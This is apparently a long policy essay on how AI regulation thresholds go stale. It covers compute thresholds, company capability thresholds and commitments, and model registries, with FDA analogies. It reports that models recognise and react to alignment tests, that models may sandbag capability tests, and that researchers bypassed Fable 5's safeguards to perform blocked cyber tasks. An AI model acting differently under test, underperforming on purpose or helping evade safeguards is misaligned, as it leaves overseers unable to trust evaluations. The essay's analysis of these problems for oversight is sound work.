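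Suppose that a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today and that the compute required falls to a third of its previous level each year. After three years, the capability takes 10^25/27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could then build a model with the capability that worried legislators while using less than 4 percent of the threshold. A little over a year later, the requirement would drop below 10^23, the figure that the Commission uses to recognise any general-purpose model.

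The table combines the two trends. It starts with GPT-4 in 2023 and uses Epoch AI's median growth rate for the largest training runs, 4.6-fold a year.

| Years after GPT-4 | Largest training run (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold | Compute for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 10 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 44 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
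| 3 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 204 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 9.4 × 10^27 | 940 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

The second year's figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released 23 months after GPT-4. The later rows are only extrapolations.

The last column is less certain than the others. The researchers' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the requirement after three years could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. They measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly. But the requirement is clearly falling, and for any halving time in that range, the fixed threshold would miss the capability within a year.

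Developers can also use compute after training. A model may do better on a hard problem if it works through a longer chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU threshold and the revoked American one do not count this compute. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute when answering. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much compute goes into each answer.

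### Whether to raise the number or lower it

These two trends seem to call for opposite corrections. Legislators should raise the threshold if too many ordinary models exceed it, and lower it if capable models fall below it. The right choice depends on what the threshold is for.

One possible aim of a threshold is to find the most advanced models, because nobody yet understands them well and they may have new abilities. In that case, the threshold should rise with the frontier. GPT-4 deserved special attention in 2023, but a model of the same ability three years later does not, however little compute it took to train.

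Another aim is to find every model that can do a particular kind of harm. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough to help someone make a weapon, it remains enough when other models become more skilled. As developers need less compute to reach that level, the threshold should fall. There may be a case for raising it later if society gets better at defending itself, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, but progress in AI alone would not justify raising it.

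The AI Act leans towards the first aim, since it compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. On that reading, 10^25 is too low. But *Recital 111* of the Act, part of the legislators' explanation of the text, says that thresholds should be strong predictors of systemic risk. A small, efficient model may pose such a risk even if it is far from the frontier. So the Commission has to decide which models the extra duties are meant to reach, and can't calculate the correct number from the size of the latest training runs alone.

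If reviewers of California's law checked only whether the 10^26 threshold still picked out the largest models, they would recommend raising it and would miss that smaller models had become more dangerous.

### The dispute over the EU threshold

Legislators foresaw that the 10^25 threshold would become outdated. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission update it by delegated act for reasons that include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. This is far quicker than the six years or more that FDA needed to change a monograph by rulemaking.

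Pressure to revise the threshold began before the duties applied. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September.

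Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate of training compute for 25 of the 33 models on its list. Only two of those estimates, for Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10^26. If the Commission had raised the threshold to that level, the other 23 models would have dropped out, including both Mistral models. According to Ansari's paper on hardware, Erben and colleagues have recommended a threshold of 10^26, together with a periodic review.

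In February 2026 the Commission included a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for implementing the Act (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. He expected tens of models to pass it in the following months.

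The Digital Omnibus gave legislators another opportunity to update the 10^25 FLOP threshold that summer. They postponed the high-risk rules and narrowed some definitions, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold among the amendments. The Commission had preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider simplification of digital law. In September, 14 months after the first reports of a planned update, Ansari's paper on inference still gave 10^25 FLOP as the figure in force.

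Meanwhile, the consequences of exceeding the threshold had become more serious. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, commission independent evaluations and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

Regulators have reasonable grounds for waiting to change the number. Companies need to know which rules apply before they spend months training a model, and a number that changes every year makes planning harder. Any replacement would also start going out of date immediately. A regulator that has only just gained its powers may want to learn about the models above the threshold before exempting most of them.

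Still, slow procedure cannot explain this delay the way it explained much of FDA's, because the Commission has the power to act and would need months rather than years. The threshold is stale by the Act's own standard, which is a comparison with the most advanced models. It is harder to say whether the threshold has ossified after so short a time, but the term will fit if it is still 10^25 in 2028, with a hundred or more models above it. The pressure so far has also come mainly from those who want a higher number, as it did with computer exports. Nobody has an equally strong commercial reason to ask the Commission to cover small, efficient models.

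### The ways around the number

The EU threshold is less rigid than a workplace exposure limit, because the Act allows exceptions for models above and below it. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP, but it can argue at the same time that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

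These exceptions could correct most of the errors in a stale number, but officials would have to review them. Suppose that every developer above the line challenged its classification and each challenge took one official 20 working days. Reviewing 103 models, the low end of the GovAI forecast, would take one person about nine years, and reviewing 306 would take about 28. The time officials spent clearing harmless models would leave them less time to look for dangerous ones below the line.

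Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had given low priority to the rules on criteria for designating smaller models. The Commission could still designate them using the general list already in the Act, which includes a model's test results, number of users and access to tools. But without more detailed criteria, developers of small models will find it hard to predict whether their models will be designated.

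### Other designs for a threshold

A relative threshold would move with the frontier automatically. For example, the law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and 6 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list would be above it. In Epoch AI's median forecast, only 11 notable models a year would meet this relative threshold by 2030, few enough that officials could examine them properly.

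But a developer would then need to know the size of its rivals' training runs, which they often keep secret. Its duties could also disappear when a competitor trained a larger model, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. A relative threshold is therefore suited to finding the most advanced models, but not to finding every model above a fixed level of danger.

Legislators could instead raise the threshold by a set percentage each year, much as some governments adjust tax bands for inflation. Developers could then calculate it years ahead, but the trend in the size of the largest runs might change. If the law raised the threshold 4.6-fold a year but the largest runs only doubled, a threshold that began at half the size of the largest run would be more than twice its size after two years, and the law would cover no runs at all.

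Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, so gains in efficiency alone would not make them obsolete. Their main drawback is that nobody can test a model until its developer has at least partly trained it. Officials also need to trust the tests, which raises problems that counting operations does not.

Some laws base a developer's duties on its size or spending. California imposes its heavier duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold spares small companies and uses a figure that accountants already check. But revenue is a better measure of whether a developer can afford to comply than of what its models can do, and a new company with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would escape the heavier duties.

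Training cost is more closely tied to the model, but a limit based on it also goes out of date as hardware gets cheaper. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", according to Epoch AI, which puts its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used a cost threshold of $100 million. A threshold at that level would have missed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though it was trained with more compute than GPT-4.

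The number of users is a better guide to how far a fault would spread. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This threshold is useful for harms that grow with use, such as errors that reach many companies through the same model. It would not help with a model that one person uses to attack a power grid. Also, nobody can count the users until after release.

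A law can also combine several of these criteria. What matters then is whether a model has to meet all of them or any one. Suppose developers release 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, and a revenue threshold covers 40, including seven. If the law requires both, it can cover at most seven of the dangerous models. If either is enough, it covers at least eight of them, but it may also bring in as many as 65 models in total. (The total can't reach 70, because at least five of the dangerous models must meet both criteria.)

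The criteria would work better in sequence. Compute is easy to measure and known in advance, so officials can use it to decide which developers have to report and run a short set of tests. They can then use the results to decide which models need the expensive safeguards. Ansari's paper on inference similarly treats compute thresholds as useful for screening models early but not enough on their own. With this sequence, a low threshold does little harm, because a harmless model above it needs only a report and some tests. Officials could lower the threshold as training became more efficient, without putting every small developer under the full rules.

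## Capability thresholds: when the tests or the commitments change

If officials use compute only to decide which models to test, they still have to decide how to act on the results. Developers do this in their own safety frameworks by setting capability thresholds, each of which ties a dangerous ability to a set of safeguards.

AI companies revise their safety frameworks often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. Capability thresholds are therefore unlikely to become fixed soon the way OSHA's workplace limits did, but the same ease of revision also lets a company weaken a good threshold.

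### From a description to a safeguard

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which the company applies in four steps:

1. It describes the ability. A model reaches the threshold if it gives someone with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
2. It tests for the ability. The biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker might get around the refusals.
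3. It allows for error. OpenAI treats the result as the least the model can do, since people may later get more out of it with better tools.
4. A group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and senior management decides. A model that has reached High needs adequate safeguards before release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) handles the margin for error differently, by setting an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level. The threshold is set low enough that a model should trigger the alert in one round of tests before it could reach the dangerous level by the next. Similarly, a town that floods when the river reaches five metres might sound its alarm at four, because the water can rise another metre while people are leaving.

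All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, since faster progress could bring every other danger sooner.

| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | has an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security controls |
| Anthropic | could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost | Security projects, monitoring of all critical AI development, and published risk reports with outside review |
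| Google DeepMind | can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost | Very high security, which it recommends for the whole industry |

If a company's researchers cost $100 million a year and AI could do all their work for $400 million, that would be cheap enough for Anthropic's threshold but probably not for Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's threshold can also be met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause.

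A capability threshold can go stale in three ways. Its description may no longer fit the danger, its test may no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, or the company may change its promised response as its models approach the threshold. In the town's case, people might build houses on lower ground, the water might rise past the top of the gauge, or the council might rewrite the evacuation plan during the flood.

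### Descriptions that no longer fit the danger

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level the policy had described, would no longer require those safeguards and would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to fit the threat more closely.

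Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been harder to define. The company revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when it considered a case in which AI makes research much faster but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it by as much, so overall progress looks normal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That aim is reasonable, but someone who stole such a model and had plenty of chips could still get the full speedup.

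Companies also disagree about which abilities belong on the list. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Google DeepMind also sharpened its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling (Google DeepMind, 2025). Seven months later, it added a lower set of "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe.

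Fixed baselines should help these descriptions last. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons against the tools of 2021, Anthropic compares some of it against the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares it against a world without generative AI. If each company compared a new model with last year's instead, every model might look like a small step, and the small steps could add up to a dangerous capability without anyone recording a large one.

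### Tests that models have outgrown

Most tests for dangerous abilities are easier than the dangerous task itself, because nobody can ask a model to build a real weapon. A low score is good evidence that the model is not dangerous, but a high score doesn't prove that it is. Similarly, someone who fails a written driving test probably shouldn't drive a lorry, but passing doesn't show that they can. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A developer can't use a saturated test to rule out the dangerous ability.

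Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests for AI research. Those tests could no longer help rule out that the model had reached the threshold then in force, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short, but it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

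Anthropic has since removed its entry-level threshold for AI research. Its July 2026 policy has only a much higher one, for AI that could replace the company's whole research staff, though Anthropic accepts that adding earlier ones may be sensible. This doesn't show that the company removed the lower threshold because the tests for it had stopped working. But outsiders would have more confidence in the change if Anthropic had first found a better test and published the result.

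More testing can sometimes settle whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It cited strong test results and expert assessments as the reason, not saturated tests. After a few more weeks of evaluations, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the threshold.

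The Remote Labor Index suggests how quickly a hard test can become easy. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

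The index doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but if a company had set a threshold of 20 percent on a similar test in October 2025, that threshold would have looked cautious, at eight times the best score then. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent, which would barely have crossed it, and Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high. The best model's odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months. If they rose as much again, the best score would be about 95 percent by the end of 2027, and the index would be nearly useless for comparing the leading models.

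This pace makes it hard to choose a margin for error. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more arithmetic. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because testing was too immature a science to determine how large the buffer should be. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, since its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Developers now have to argue more broadly that a model is far enough from a threshold. The argument can use the latest evidence, but outsiders can't check it as easily as they could compare a score with a published number.

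### Models that suspect a test

Even a test that is hard enough may mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in the institute's test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

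A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily act on it. But the figure means testers have very little evidence of how the model behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 of 100 trials, testers will see it misbehave about twice. If it suspects one in only 10 of 100 real tasks, it will misbehave in about 45, more than twenty times the rate the test showed.

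Testers could look only at the 4 percent of cases in which the model raised no suspicion. In 1,000 trials that would leave 40, and those might be unusual in other ways, for example because the tasks were short or dull.

Test awareness is especially damaging to a fixed test. Regulators like to give every model the same test so they can compare the results. But if each new model is better at recognising the test, its score may improve while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same or gets worse. Testers can write new scenarios that look more like real work and keep them secret, but then they can compare new models with older ones less accurately. Brundage and colleagues propose outside audits whose conclusions lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold.

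Capability tests face a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could. Under its framework, OpenAI either finds a way to draw out the model's full ability or assumes a cautious upper limit on it. The second option is safer when nobody knows how much the model is underperforming, but it may put expensive safeguards on a harmless model.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

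A good description and a good test achieve little if the company doesn't respond as it promised. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let the company deploy or store a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready, though the policy allowed interim measures in some cases.

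Anthropic (2026) announced the third version on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, so it has dropped the unconditional commitment to pause.

Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

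Anthropic kept some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, those that reach its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is when a commitment to pause would set Anthropic back the most. Anthropic itself judges whether that situation has arisen. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

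OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take their rivals' models into account. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few protections. It does not attach OpenAI's conditions to this judgement.

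This reasoning can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result for all of them. Suppose attackers have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if one poorly protected model is available, and an 11 percent chance if there are two. Each of two companies can truthfully say that its model adds only one percentage point, given that the other's is already available. If neither had released a model, the chance would have been zero. Anthropic deals with part of this problem by promising to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when those models add little to the total risk. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

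Critics don't think this replaces a promise to stop. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft of the new policy, told *Time* magazine in February that without fixed tripwires the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment to raise the alarm. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the company's new lower thresholds but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

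Anthropic can reply that changing a promise openly is more honest than keeping one it expects to break. The company is probably also right that a pause by one company would do little if its rivals carried on at full speed. But the old commitment was useful because it gave competitors and governments some reason to believe that Anthropic would stop if they did. The new promises provide less of that assurance, and they would be more convincing if someone outside the company judged whether the conditions had been met.

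Laws on frontier AI have not removed this freedom. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but they may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Companies also keep their legal duties and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under the California law and the EU's AI Act, while the thresholds for Astra came from the Preparedness Framework.

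### Astra at the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to act on its promise in August 2026. Its 2025 framework committed the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, which the framework did not yet include. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

When OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra on 7 August, it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new, stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. Other work on Astra continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.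 It still had not updated the framework.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

OpenAI did not simply ignore the threshold, since it adopted these measures despite their drawbacks. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also limited access to Astra's strongest cyber tools, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate work on repairing security flaws.

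It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise. The framework allowed development to resume once the company had specified adequate safeguards, and it tightened its controls within days. But it chose those controls while an unreleased product was on hold until they were in place, and it decided for itself when they were good enough. If OpenAI had published the Critical standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared its actions with that standard.

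### Forecasts under the EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to make developers prepare earlier. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter define "systemic risk tiers" for the serious risks their models pose. These tiers are levels of danger, described mainly by what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The companies also describe the safeguards each tier would need.

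Each signatory must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain its assumptions and how uncertain they are. It may also use forecasts made jointly with other developers.

For example, a company might estimate a 20 percent chance of reaching the next tier within six months and a 60 percent chance within a year. If the security upgrade for that tier takes nine months, the company can't wait for a test to confirm the ability, because the model would then go nine months without the protection it needs. Even if work begins at once, the model has at least a 20 percent chance of reaching the tier before the upgrade is finished. The company might therefore plan to slow its training as well.

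OpenAI had already done something similar without a formal forecast. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out the extra safeguards, testing and security it was preparing.

One weakness of the duty is that companies define their own tiers, so a company that sets the next tier very high can truthfully forecast that it is years away. Forecasts can also go stale, because the code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks only once a year. If models are replaced every six months, a forecast could be two generations old before it is reassessed. Progress can also be hard to forecast. The Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent in 13 months, which few people would have predicted from the first figure.

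Even a poor forecast can be useful if someone checks it. If a company expected to reach a tier in 2029 and reached it in 2027, the Commission's AI Office would have good reason to question its next estimate and ask for a wider margin. The public may not be able to make the same check, because signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

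## Model registries: what an approval of an AI model would cover

Because developers can rewrite their own thresholds, a government may prefer to decide which models the public can use and keep an official list of them. It would then have to define what each entry refers to. This was easy for FDA when it added bemotrizinol to the sunscreen list.

Bemotrizinol is the same molecule today as it was in 2005, when FDA received the first application for it. The conditions on its entry limit how much of it a sunscreen can contain, and nobody can release an improved bemotrizinol under the old name. But AI developers often train a model further, rewrite the standing instructions it receives with every request, connect it to a search engine or replace the filters that screen its answers. Customers may see the same product name throughout.

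### Four things an approval could name

Suppose officials test a model in March, when it can only answer questions from what it learned in training, and clear it for release. In June the developer lets it browse the internet and fill in forms on websites. In September the developer trains it again on records of office work, which makes it much better at long tasks. Whether the March approval still holds depends on what the approval named.

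| The approval names | After internet access in June | After new training in September |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Still holds | Lapses |
| The version | Holds unless the developer changes the version number | Holds unless the developer changes the version number |
| The system | Lapses | Lapses |
| The developer | Still holds | Still holds |

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them, and they largely determine how it responds. Officials could identify an approved model by a digital fingerprint of its weights file, a short code that changes if any weight does. The fingerprint would reveal the September training but not the internet access, which leaves the weights unchanged, although a model that can act on websites can do harm that one confined to answering questions can't. Approving only those exact weights would also be too strict.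 *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that two distinct models may differ only by a small amount of fine-tuning, which is brief extra training for a particular purpose. A developer that fine-tuned its model to write dates correctly would lose the approval.

A version is whatever the developer releases under one name and number, so the developer controls how much an approval covers. A regulator could instead define in law what counts as a new version. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models do something similar for companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add almost 10^25, which is nearly the EU's threshold for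 systemic risk, and still stay below one third.

The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and rules about who may use it. Approving the system comes closest to approving what people use, and both changes in the example would need a new review. But systems change often. If five developers each have four products and alter each one every week, officials would have to do 1,040 reviews a year. At 20 working days per review, that would take about 95 people. If officials instead reviewed only new weights, and each developer produced two new models a year, there would be 10 reviews a year, which one person could do.

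Finally, officials could approve the developer, much as a health inspector passes a restaurant's kitchen rather than each meal. Both changes could then go ahead, provided the company followed its approved procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Their argument is about regulation in general and doesn't require anyone to approve developers, but their approach would also avoid having to decide when a model has become a different one. The weakness of approving developers is that a careful company can still release a dangerous model, so a buyer would learn little about a model from its developer's approval.

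None of these works well alone, but they could be combined, as in the sunscreen list. FDA's entry for bemotrizinol names the molecule and sets conditions on concentration and form. An entry for a model could name the weights and set conditions on tools and safeguards, such as "no internet access" or "only behind this filter or a stricter one". In the example, the June change would break a condition, and the September training would produce weights that the entry doesn't name. The developer that only wanted to correct its dates would still need a quicker way to make harmless changes.

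### Lists that already exist

Governments already keep lists of AI products, but an entry means something different on each.

| List | What an entry names | Effect of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI filings | A model or service offered to the public | Permits, after an assessment |
| The EU database | A high-risk AI system, or one its provider has exempted | Records what the provider filed |
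| FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices | A medical device | Records a permission that FDA gave separately |

China's list of generative AI services is the closest to an approved list of models. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Technical rules from 2024 required companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a sample of answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was not supposed to answer. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Companies that build an app on a listed model go through a simpler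 local registration.

The Chinese term means "filing", but a service cannot lawfully open to the public until it has completed the process. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, regards the process as a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The tests partly support this view, since many of them concern political content. The list therefore shows that a government can process hundreds of models, but not that it can judge whether they are dangerous in the way that worries frontier developers.

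FDA's list of AI medical devices contained more than 1,200 devices by July 2025, most of them programs that help doctors read scans. FDA authorised each device before the manufacturer could sell it. But the list has no legal effect, and FDA warns that it is not comprehensive, so an AI device missing from it may be legal.

### How FDA handles devices that change

FDA clears most of these devices by "substantial equivalence", a procedure often called 510(k) after its section of the law. The manufacturer compares the new device with an earlier legal one, called the predicate, that has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial. Once cleared, the new device can serve as the predicate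 for a later one.

Comparing each device with an earlier one saves a lot of testing, but faults can pass from one device to the next. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of a metal hip implant through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to implants that were on sale before Congress required any review. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

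Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied devices recalled between 2017 and 2021 for faults that could cause grave injury or death, the most serious class of recall. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they identified, 44 percent had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Devices with such a predicate were about 6.4 times as likely to undergo a serious recall as devices without one. Some of this difference may arise because certain kinds of device are riskier, whatever FDA compares them with. But a voluntary recall doesn't stop other manufacturers from using the device as a predicate, so the procedure does little to prevent new devices from being cleared by comparison with faulty ones.

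A regulator that approved each AI model by comparing it with the last would run the same risk. If the regulator treated a new model as equivalent to its predecessor whenever it was at most 10 percent more capable, the tenth successor could be 2.6 times as capable as the model officials originally tested, even if every comparison was accurate.

FDA's other method suits software better. In December 2022 Congress let FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and the risks they might bring. It can then make those changes without a new submission. To guard against drift, Congress allowed only the version that FDA cleared, before any planned changes, to serve as a predicate.

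For a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every year, provided the new version still finds at least 94 percent of the tumours in a fixed set of images and raises no more false alarms. The manufacturer would have to go back to FDA if it wanted the program to read brain scans. The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

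Plans like this would solve the problem of the wrongly written dates. They would help much less with the September training, because a general-purpose model does thousands of things rather than one, as the X-ray program does. A plan could require the retrained model to pass the same safety tests as before, but nobody could list in advance every ability it might gain. Internet access is easier to handle, since a developer that knows beforehand it wants to add browsing could ask officials to test the model with browsing in March, even if customers would not get it until June.

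### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no official list of approved models, but in June 2026 the government began to influence which ones companies could release. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

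Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

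The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the shutdown to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made that point in an open letter.

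These 19 days show how much depends on what an approval or a ban names. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more guardrails. The reported flaw was in Fable's guardrails, yet the controls covered both models. Mythos returned first, even though it has fewer guardrails. In late June, the government allowed Anthropic to release it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Officials were in effect judging each model's safeguards and who could use it, as well as its capabilities.

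The repair also involved the system around the model. Anthropic (2026) describes working with the government to train a better classifier, a program that screens requests. A registry entry that named only Fable 5's weights could not have recorded this change. The controls also reached well beyond Anthropic's own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their duties could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a controlled model.

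Any approval that officials gave on 1 July would soon have needed an update. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with changed safety measures on 1 September. Version 5.2 followed in November.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

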